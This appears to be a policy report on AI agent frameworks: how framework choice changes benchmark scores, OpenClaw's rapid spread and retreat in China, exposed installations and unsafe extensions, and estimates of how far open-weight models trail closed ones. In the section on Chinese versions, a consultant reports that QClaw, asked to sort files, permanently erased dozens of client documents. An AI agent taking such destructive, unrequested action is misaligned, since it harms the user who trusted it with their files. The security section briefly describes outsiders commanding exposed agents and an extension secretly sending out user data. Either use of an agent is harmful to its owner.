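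Wang and Huang's results suggest that final checks may help an agent less than expected. Their framework, Mingbird, treats work as finished only after several automatic checks pass. In an earlier paper, *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), they estimated that these checks raised scores by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they later switched off all six checks at four model sizes, they could not distinguish any of the changes in average score from chance. Removing a different rule, which stops the model from repeating the same action, lowered the smallest model's score by 0.411. A final check can detect that a file is missing, but a model stuck repeating the same action still won't write it.

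### What changes when only the framework changes

The largest recent effect of changing the framework comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard framework and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own context management. The standard framework carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records.

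These are the best scores from each framework, at different settings for how long the model reasons. At the "high" setting the scores were 54.8 and 99.9 percent, and at the "low" setting they were 17.5 and 98.0 percent. On the games the model solved with both frameworks, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the second. So the model could already play the games, and the standard framework was making it work out the rules repeatedly. ARC Prize keeps the standard version because it treats every developer's model alike, and now publishes both scores. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source framework, claims an even larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. But it is reporting on its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games.

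Open-weight models also gain from a better framework, but the size of the gain varies widely. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) tested OpenClaw and six other frameworks on 350 real programming problems. With GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from Z.ai, the frameworks scored between 62.9 and 73.1 percent, and OpenClaw scored 71.2. The two lowest scores came from GenericAgent and a version derived from it, which were also the cheapest to run. The other five frameworks were within 4.4 points of each other. The way a framework was connected to the test made a much larger difference. When OpenClaw was connected through a minimal adapter, the same model solved only 19.3 percent of the problems, mostly because the grading program could not apply the changes it submitted.

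Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three frameworks on 642 problems. Across frameworks, Kimi K3's scores differed by 1.7 points, GLM-5.3's by 0.9 and Inkling's by 7.5. The two stronger models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, solved at least 95 percent of the problems in every framework, so their scores had little room to differ. The framework had a bigger effect on Kimi K3's token use, which was 1.3 million tokens per solved problem in one framework and 2.6 million in another.

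Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that most such comparisons never test whether switching frameworks changes the score more than rerunning the old one would. They put seven models through three frameworks and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard problems, changing the framework altered about 13 percent of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same system. No framework was consistently best, but there were real differences for particular pairs of model and framework. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, which Liu and Han ran on their own machines, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A 10-point gap from a single run on a few dozen problems is therefore weak evidence that one framework is better.

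| Model | Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Puzzle games | 62.7 | 99.9 | ARC Prize |
| Gemma 4 E2B, a small model | 18 file-producing tasks | at most 27.1 | 82.1 | Wang and Huang |
| GLM 5.1 | 350 programming problems | 62.9 | 73.1 | Zheng and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Writing whole programs | 45.1 | 52.8 | Hu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Repairing programs | 33.7 | 34.3 | Hu and colleagues |
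| Kimi K3 | 642 programming problems | 96.0 | 97.7 | Dan and colleagues |

The results are reasonably consistent. A framework matters most when the model is too small to stay on task, or when the framework discards information the model needs. A strong model fixing ordinary bugs gets similar scores with any competent framework. Wang and Huang designed both Mingbird and the tasks it did well on, so their figure probably overstates how much a small model would gain on other tasks.

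For the spread of AI capability between countries, the most important fact about frameworks is that some of the competent ones are free. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.8 on whole programs in Claude Code, Anthropic's closed product, and 52.5 in OpenCode, which anyone can download. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of framework design, found that more complex frameworks are not reliably better.

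### Putting a different model in the same framework

A framework can usually run on models from several suppliers. If the Nairobi company had been using an American closed model through OpenClaw and the supplier closed the company's account, the service would be interrupted until the engineer changed three settings: the address to which OpenClaw sends requests, the model's name and the access key. The new address could belong to a Chinese developer, an American company that hosts a Chinese model, or a computer in the company's own office. The rest of the system, including the shipment login, the WhatsApp account and the saved notes, would stay the same.

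Switching an agent to a different model can take only a small change. The software behind *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, lets researchers change either the model or the framework through a single configuration. Liu and Han ran Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models in Claude Code through a layer that translates between the companies' formats. The Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates that Chinese models cost between a twentieth and a fifth as much as American ones, and reports that many people running agents choose them to save money. It also reports that Anthropic began charging Claude Code subscribers extra to use OpenClaw, so the supplier of a closed model still has some influence over people who use an open framework.

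Replacing the model can make the system much less effective even if it keeps running. The new model may be less capable, particularly if it has to fit on one office machine. Hidden reasoning that a supplier preserves on its own servers doesn't transfer to a competitor's model, and a large part of Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 may depend on that preserved reasoning. Saved notes transfer easily because they are plain text, but the instructions around them are tailored to how the old model behaves.

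The new model may also work poorly with the framework. *When Agents Fail* (2026) measured how often runs were operationally valid, separately from whether they solved the problem. At least 94 percent of DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview's runs were valid in each of the four frameworks, while Kimi K2.7's rate ranged from 26 to 96 percent. Liu and Han cite another study in which models fine-tuned on records from one framework lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

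Compliance with rules can change as well. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules under five arrangements. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant when a reviewer checked its work, at 93.6 percent, and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy, at 82.1 percent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's compliance hardly changed. With 156 cases for each combination, the rankings are uncertain, but a bank could not assume that a new model would follow its rules as well as the old one did. Properly testing a new combination may take weeks, even though changing the settings takes minutes. A company cut off from its model without warning would have to stop using the agent or run it untested during that time.

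### Why framework code is hard to control

Mingbird's core is about 12,000 lines of Python. At roughly 40 characters a line, that is half a megabyte, which is small enough to email and about three million times smaller than the files for Kimi K3. The makers of mini-SWE-agent advertise it as a 100-line agent. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 solved 97.5 percent of problems with mini-SWE-agent, within 0.2 points of the model's best result.

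People can also rebuild a framework by hand from a description, which nobody can do with a leading model's weights. Hu and colleagues added five features to mini-SWE-agent and recovered most of the commercial products' advantage. An effective ban on a particular framework would therefore inconvenience users for a while but would not stop them from running agents.

Open frameworks are harder for a government to restrict than models, which have an identifiable developer and release date. Frameworks grow through many small contributions, and Liu and Han cite a finding that popular ones publish more than two releases a day, so a list of controlled versions would be out of date almost immediately. Anyone can also copy the code to another site and continue developing it under a different name.

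A framework's nationality is just as hard to determine. Mingbird's two authors work in Beijing, at a university and at the phone company Honor. They built it for Microsoft's Windows, tested it with models from Google and Alibaba, and published it under a licence that allows free copying. OpenClaw's origins are similarly mixed. China's October 2026 draft controls include entries on agents, and they will have to account for software with such mixed origins.

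### Who maintains the main projects, and what they can still do

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed a framework called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard file that gives coding agents instructions about a project. The top-tier members, all American, are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another 97 organisations had joined by February 2026, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* by Nalley (2026), who chairs the governing board and works for Amazon Web Services.

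Membership in the foundation does not give control over the code. The board decides on budgets, new members and new projects, while each project sets its own technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). MCP's existing maintainers still decide what goes into the standard, after public proposals. The US government could put pressure on the American companies that fund the foundation and employ people who work on its projects, but it could not use that pressure to take back copies of the code or stop developers elsewhere from following a published standard.

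Maintainers have the most influence through defaults, because many users never change them. They choose which actions need a person's approval, which folders an agent can open, how long a command may run and which model the installer suggests. Even an obscure default can have a large effect. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B was associated with answers that stopped at the length limit because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue.

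Maintainers can repair such faults through updates, but only for users who install them, and users have some reason to hesitate. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) ran one open-weight Qwen model through 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code framework. Liu and Han report that scores did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled. An operator who skips updates to avoid higher bills will also miss the security fixes in those updates.

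Extension registries, the online catalogues from which users add tools and skills to a framework, also give maintainers some control. A registry's operator can scan extensions for malicious code, require publishers to identify themselves, and remove dangerous extensions. Removal does not necessarily disable copies already in use, and users can still install extensions from other sites. A registry can therefore protect the Nairobi company from a malicious shipping tool, but it can do little to stop someone who wants a harmful extension and knows where to find it.

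## How OpenClaw spread through China

Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw in November 2025, and four months later students, retirees and office workers in China were queuing for help installing it. During those months the project used the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). In the same period, Steinberger joined OpenAI and handed the code to a foundation. Chinese companies needed no contract to use the code. Their engineers could copy it, connect it to a Chinese model and sell the result. Journalists, security firms and Chinese agencies all followed OpenClaw's spread in China, which makes it the best-documented case of an open framework moving between countries.

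### Why so many people installed it

On a Friday in early March 2026, nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where company engineers installed OpenClaw on visitors' laptops for free. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) is named after the Chinese nickname for running such an agent, which refers to OpenClaw's red logo. Baidu held similar sessions in Beijing. The events reached few people directly. Tencent Cloud alone passed 100,000 OpenClaw users, according to China Innovation Watch, about 100 times the number who queued in Shenzhen.

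The queues worked mainly as publicity. In *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China* (Ruwitch, 2026), an organiser in Beijing says many people didn't really know what OpenClaw was but worried about not having it. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) took the queues as evidence that ordinary people couldn't manage the software alone. The trade in paid installation supports that view. The Council on Foreign Relations describes one Beijing programmer whose installation side job grew to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks.

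Cloud companies made OpenClaw much easier to set up. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu began renting out servers on which customers could install it with little or no technical work. The software was free, but customers paid for the server and for every request to a model. Interesse writes in *China's Agentic AI Boom* that customers who start on one company's cloud tend to stay there as their use grows, so each provider had a reason to move quickly. The same companies also own many of the apps an agent needs. Tencent could connect its agents to WeChat, while Americans who wanted to reach OpenClaw through WhatsApp or iMessage had to set up the connection themselves.

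Cheap domestic models made it affordable to leave an agent running. Yang Fangxian, founder of the Chinese company 53AI, estimated that two tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and 9 dollars with a foreign one, according to the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026). That is a 64-fold difference. Estimates from OpenRouter range from five- to twentyfold, so he may have picked a favourable example, but even that gap is large for someone paying out of their own pocket.

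City subsidies probably had little to do with the first wave. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 10 million yuan (1.4 million dollars) to "one-person companies", whose founders use agents in place of staff, and Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses in robotics and industry. These grants were for businesses, so retirees with laptops could not claim them. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that Longgang was still asking for public comments on a draft subsidy for OpenClaw apps in the week after Tencent's event. The coverage gives only the maximum grants, not the amounts that cities paid.

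National targets help explain why cities and companies joined in. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) describes a goal of over 70 percent of enterprises using agents by 2027 in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing. Local governments compete to show that they support such priorities, as they had a year earlier with DeepSeek's R1. Weijinresearch's *China is Devouring OpenClaw Raw* reports that chipmakers rushed to adapt their products to R1 and local governments followed. Many people in China were also already using generative AI. Fortune (2026) cites an official count of more than 600 million users in December 2025, up 142 percent from a year earlier.

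Nobody has measured the effect of each cause separately, so the order of events is the best available guide to which mattered most. In early February, a month before the Tencent queue and Longgang's draft, the security firm SecurityScorecard already found more OpenClaw installations open to the internet in China than in any other country, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Cheap models were available by then, and Tencent Cloud had been working on its one-click version since about January. Those two causes therefore probably contributed most to OpenClaw's spread, while the events and subsidies added to a trend already under way.

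### What the Chinese versions changed

Dozens of Chinese companies released tools like OpenClaw within a few weeks. Some packaged OpenClaw itself with an easier installer, and others built similar frameworks of their own.

OpenClaw lets users choose their model, but a company that makes both a framework and a model has good reason to build in its own. Xiaomi began limited tests of Miclaw on its phones on 6 March. Miclaw runs on Xiaomi's MiMo model and has more than 50 functions, such as managing messages and calendars. The model developers MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released MaxClaw, Kimi Claw and AutoClaw respectively. A free framework with a built-in model can bring in paying customers, and a source at Moonshot told Caixin that the craze had sharply increased the company's subscriptions.

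Many versions also moved the agent off the user's computer. Baidu's DuClaw runs in Baidu's cloud and opens in a web browser, so a mistake is less likely to damage files on the customer's laptop. But Baidu's machines hold the material the customer gives the agent, and the customer again relies on hosted access, even though the underlying framework is open. Tencent's QClaw, by contrast, runs on the user's own computer and receives instructions through WeChat.

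Business versions added tighter permissions. Chinese headlines collected on DoNews' *openclaw* page describe Baidu's DuMate, launched around 22 March, as having a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can reach) and controls on which operations the agent may carry out. Tencent's ClawPro followed on 2 April with three levels of control over token spending. Tencent had tested WorkBuddy, its agent for office work, on more than 2,000 of its non-technical employees. These are the makers' own descriptions. Engineers at ByteDance's cloud business warned that OpenClaw still needed isolation and a log of the agent's actions to be safe in the cloud.

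Chinese versions of OpenClaw were not necessarily safe either. A consultant in Shanghai told The Wire China that he asked QClaw, one of them, to sort his files into two folders and it permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports for clients. Still, Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that official warnings drove many users from the original to Chinese versions, which they saw as safer.

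The companies that built directly on OpenClaw still depended on its maintainers. An update in late March changed how the framework handles extensions and disabled many of them, including one that connected it to WeChat. In early April ByteDance opened an official mirror, a copy of the project's downloads on servers in China. The mirror makes downloading easier but gives ByteDance no say over what goes into the next version.

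### Exposed installations and unsafe extensions

OpenClaw is designed to run privately on its owner's machine, but many owners set it up so that anyone on the internet could reach its controls. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the firm found more than 40,000 such installations in its first 24 hours of scanning, in February 2026. It found that 12,812 of them had flaws that could let an attacker take over the whole machine. Infosecurity Magazine puts the vulnerable share at 63 percent, while SecurityScorecard's page puts it at 35.4 percent. The lower figure probably counts only the takeover flaws, since 12,812 is about a third of 40,000.

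A stranger who reaches an agent's controls can often get into the services it uses as well, because agents store passwords and access keys for them. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, examined a case from January in which a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages. The researcher could read the stored credentials for connected applications and give the agents commands. An exposed agent is more dangerous than an exposed chatbot because the attacker gains every permission the owner has granted it.

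Extensions add another risk. The security company Snyk found critical flaws, which may be accidental, in 13 percent of the extensions on two popular registries. Cisco's researchers also documented an extension that sent users' data elsewhere without their knowledge.

China's National Cybersecurity Alert Center reported that nearly 23,000 OpenClaw users in the country had assets exposed to the internet. Like SecurityScorecard's figures, this number measures exposure to attack. The number of users who lost data or money is unknown.

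### Warnings, restrictions and subsidies at the same time

Central agencies responded within days of the Tencent event, in several different ways:

| Date in 2026 | Body | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 9 March | CNCERT, the national computer emergency team | Warned that default or careless settings could expose users to attack | Public warning |
| Same week | Industry ministry's vulnerability database | Told users to run the latest official version, limit permissions and keep logs | Public guidance |
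| 10 March | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Announced trials of trustworthiness standards for agents from late March | Planned standards |
| 11 March | People's Bank of China | Called for "prudent" management of AI in finance | Remarks at a conference |
| 11 March | Central authorities, according to Bloomberg | Told state enterprises, agencies and banks not to install OpenClaw on office devices | Press report of instructions |
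| Early May | Cyberspace Administration, National Development and Reform Commission and industry ministry | Issued opinions on the use of agents | National policy document |

MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) reports the CNCERT alert, and most of the other March entries come from Tom's Hardware. The Tom's Hardware headline says China "bans" OpenClaw from government computers, but the article says the government "warned" state enterprises and agencies not to install it. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) adds that the restrictions extended to personal phones on company networks and that bank employees had to declare existing installations. Tom's Hardware, CyberDesserts and Gordon all rely on Bloomberg, and none cites a published order.

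An employer's instruction can amount to a ban for a bank clerk, and the Council on Foreign Relations later wrote that OpenClaw was banned in state-owned enterprises and several schools. But these measures did not make the software illegal in China, and private companies and individuals could keep using it. Tencent launched ClawPro for businesses three weeks after Bloomberg's report.

Meanwhile, Longgang was collecting comments on its subsidy. The two policies had different targets, since the restrictions covered offices that hold sensitive records and the subsidy was for start-ups, but they could still conflict where a subsidised start-up sells to a state enterprise. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, told Bloomberg that regulators were moving unusually fast but that adoption was still outpacing them.

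### Did China overtake the United States?

The claim that China overtook the United States in OpenClaw use rests on one SecurityScorecard count from mid-March 2026, which found 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations uses this count to say that Chinese usage was nearly double American usage. SecurityScorecard's scanner looks for installations it can reach over the internet. It does not count users or measure how much work their agents do.

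Counting installations by scanning the internet probably overstates China's share. Scanners usually can't detect a laptop behind a home router but can often detect a rented server, and Chinese companies were selling OpenClaw on rented servers. About half of the 63,070 installations that the scanning company Censys detected on 31 March were on the clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* cites researchers who said that Alibaba Cloud's large share of an earlier count might reflect what scanners can detect more than where people use the software. The Censys scan also missed many installations within China, since Tencent Cloud's 100,000 OpenClaw users outnumber all the installations it found in the country.

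Other counts differ on which country was ahead. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* put the United States first and China second on 31 January. Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* showed the two almost level in late July. Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* on 1 September that the United States had moved ahead.

| Date in 2026 | Source | China | United States |
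|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Second | First |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | First | Second |
| Mid-March | SecurityScorecard | 85,000 | 48,900 |
| Late July | Bitsight | 21,241 | 20,417 |
| 1 September | Capelouto | Second | First |

The firms use different methods, so the fall from 85,000 to 21,241 is weak evidence of how many people stopped using OpenClaw. CyberDesserts also compares different firms' counts when it calculates a 53 percent fall in exposure over six weeks, from SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 to Censys's count of 31 March. But SecurityScorecard's mid-March figures for China and the United States alone add up to 133,900. Either almost all of the fall came in the last two weeks of March, or part of it comes from switching scanners.

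China probably had more visible installations than the United States in February and March, but it had fewer per person. SecurityScorecard's count works out at 61 installations per million people in China (population about 1.4 billion) and 144 per million in the United States (about 340 million).

China's National Data Administration publishes a broader figure, the country's daily token use, which rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion in March 2026. Interesse attributes the increase to agents, but the total covers every kind of AI use. Other countries don't publish an equivalent, so this figure can't settle how China compares with them either.

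### What remained by late 2026

Many people lost interest in OpenClaw almost as quickly as they had found it, and some installers were soon charging to remove it. By September a Chinese technology outlet was calling it a relic of the past. Capelouto gives the difficulty of setting it up and the cost of tokens as the main reasons. In the spring, a blogger quoted by Global Voices had calculated that users needed either a small computer costing at least 4,300 yuan or a basic cloud server at 50 to 200 yuan a month. By the same calculation, a cheap Chinese model added 30 to 80 yuan a month for very light use, but real work could cost tens or hundreds of yuan a day. The installation events had hidden these costs, because installing the software cost less than running it.

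Agents themselves lasted better, mostly in workplaces and under Chinese brands. The Express Tribune's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, lists Doubao Work, QwenWork and Kimi Work among the products that followed OpenClaw. It describes how an employee of the dairy company Mengniu with no programming background used WorkBuddy to build a tool for diagnosing sick cattle. Mengniu says assessing a case at a farm now takes two hours instead of a day and a half.

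The same story cites a survey by the Shaqiu think tank, which found that 40.3 percent of Chinese enterprises used agents in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3 percent in late 2024. OpenClaw can't account for all of that rise, since it did not exist for most of the period. In a KPMG survey, 88 percent of organisations were building agents into their systems, but only 24 percent reported a return on several uses of AI. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the China Center for Information Industry Development, told Xinhua that agents are still too unreliable for long tasks and that data leaks and unauthorised actions are holding back wider use.

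In early May, three national bodies issued the most general rules to come out of the episode, a set of opinions that encourage safe deployment and describe nineteen uses for agents across the economy. Such opinions usually direct officials and set priorities, and companies seldom face penalties under them. The standards planned in March are more specific. According to Interesse, they are to cover what an agent may access, whether users can see what it does, and how to control risky behaviour. Meanwhile, Beijing kept pushing for wider use, with a target of over 90 percent adoption of agents and other AI applications by 2030. The draft export controls of October 2026 separately address sending agents abroad.

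### How much openness explains

OpenClaw's open code let five large cloud companies launch competing services within weeks. None of them had to negotiate with Steinberger, and no foreign supplier could later withdraw the code. A closed American agent could have entered the Chinese market only with its owner's consent and probably the US government's tolerance. The case is strong evidence that open code removes the need for such permission, because the companies did copy and adapt the framework.

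OpenClaw's spread through China is weak evidence that openness causes fast adoption. People in every country could download the same code, so openness can't explain why queues formed in Shenzhen in particular. Cheap models, the cloud companies and those companies' control of popular apps are better explanations, and a hosted product can benefit from all three. ByteDance's Doubao, a hosted chatbot, had 315 million users in March 2026, about 3,000 times the number of OpenClaw users that Tencent Cloud had reported.

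OpenClaw also became famous because it spread, and reporters did not cover frameworks that Chinese users ignored. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many claims about Chinese strength in AI wrongly treat "examples as the whole landscape". Testing the effect of openness would require comparing several open and closed agents, including ones that failed, sold in the same country at similar prices.

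## How far open models trail closed ones, and what narrows the gap

Cheap Chinese models helped OpenClaw spread, but the best closed models were still more capable. Researchers usually measure the gap by the lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months. Researchers use different tests and rules for what counts as matching, so two estimates can disagree without either being wrong.

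### Calculating a lag from two curves

Imagine a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side. One line follows the best score any closed model has reached so far, and the other follows the best score of any open-weight model. The vertical distance between the lines on a given day is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the lag. If an open model that comes out on date D scores S, and the first closed model to score at least S came out on date T, then:

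lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, which matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. So GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind by one measure and 9 points behind by the other.

If an index rises steadily, points convert to months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which the best score has been rising by 14 or 15 points a year. A gap of 5 points on that index is therefore about four months:

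5 ÷ 14.5 × 12 ≈ 4.1 months

Scores rise in jumps, so the measured lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months, while counting from GPT-5 gives more than eight. A straight line between the two closed models passes 151.6 in late September, which gives about seven. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the scores because this favours neither side, but concedes that they can hide a sudden change in the trend.

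The scores are also uncertain. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch's researchers measured how far back they had to go to find a leading closed model that was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. They recalculated the index from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. The lag averaged four months by this test, and six months when the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about six and a half months at 14.5 points a year, so Epoch's headline figure of four months is at the generous end for open models.

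Epoch's daily average also includes the wait between open releases, when the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The calculation by yaroslavvb leaves out that wait because it measures the lag only on the day an open model comes out.

### The main estimates and where the press figures come from

Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened, because it is smaller than the difference between Epoch's two matching rules. The lag also varies widely between cases. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of unusual machine-learning problems, reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1, the first highly capable open model that reasons at length before answering, came out only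 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. On simulated company networks, where an attack takes dozens of steps, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, from just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not the best closed model even when it was new. The published range of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on the longer attacks. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January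 and September 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models in May 2026. It tested five subjects and combined the results with a method from school examinations, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. On the scale CAISI uses to report ability, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

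Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. UK AISI had also matched GLM-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 on its short hacking tasks. Because two institutes reached this result with different tests, the four-month gap on short hacking tasks is one of the better-supported figures.

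By autumn 2026, higher estimates of the gap were circulating. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that an Epoch report put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 "in intelligence". The original report, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, covers only hacking skills and compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. The same Tom's Hardware article warns of a gap of "up to nine months" if chip shortages and tighter defences against copying slow Chinese developers, but it names no source for this projection.

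The article gives Mozilla's estimate from September as three to six months, while Tom's Hardware had reported it at the time as four. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a similar range of six to nine months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes his estimate without giving any method. He was comparing the United States with China, which is slightly different from comparing closed models with open ones. The two gaps are similar at present because China's best models are mostly open. On Epoch's index, for example, Alibaba's hosted Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, below the open Kimi K2.6. Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress on competition with China, was more cautious, saying only that Chinese models lag by "several months or more".

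China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Converting this difference in scores into a lag in months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. On Epoch's index, 3 percent of GPT-5.5's score would be 4.7 points, or about four months of progress.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and closed models on a broad index, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
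| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five subjects | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |
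| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, autumn 2026 | A projection for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks put V4 Pro about level with US models from two months earlier, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three maths contests, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it, and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

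Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, either deliberately or by training on web pages that contain the questions. Epoch thinks this probably explains why open models do worse on private tests, and warns that its own estimates may therefore understate the gap. V4 Pro's low score on PortBench could also reflect a real weakness with long tasks, since PortBench is longer and harder than a maths question. SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, is a fairer comparison, and V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on it. The 16-point gap on PortBench suggests some tuning, but two tests are too few to show how much. CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

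The measured gap also depends on how testers run the models. For the maths tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also gives every model the same agent framework, which makes the comparison even but may leave out gains that a developer's own product provides. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get the best from them.

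A token limit can hide what a model is capable of. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, had the usual limit when it completed half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens, the task length at which it succeeded half the time rose to 10.5 hours. If closed models use extra tokens better than open ones do, a low limit makes the lag look shorter. This did not happen on UK AISI's short tasks, where raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens did not change which closed models it matched to the open ones.

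Measuring the lag at equal cost would favor open models, but none of the estimates above does this. In UK AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The price of one attempt with Opus 4.5 would therefore buy more than forty attempts with V4-Pro.

Developers of closed models also hold some models back, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and notes that companies sometimes keep their strongest models private for safety or commercial reasons. CAISI had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 80 percent on PortBench, compared with 42 percent for GLM-5.2. UK AISI measured some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and says its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models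 will repeat those jumps after the same delay.

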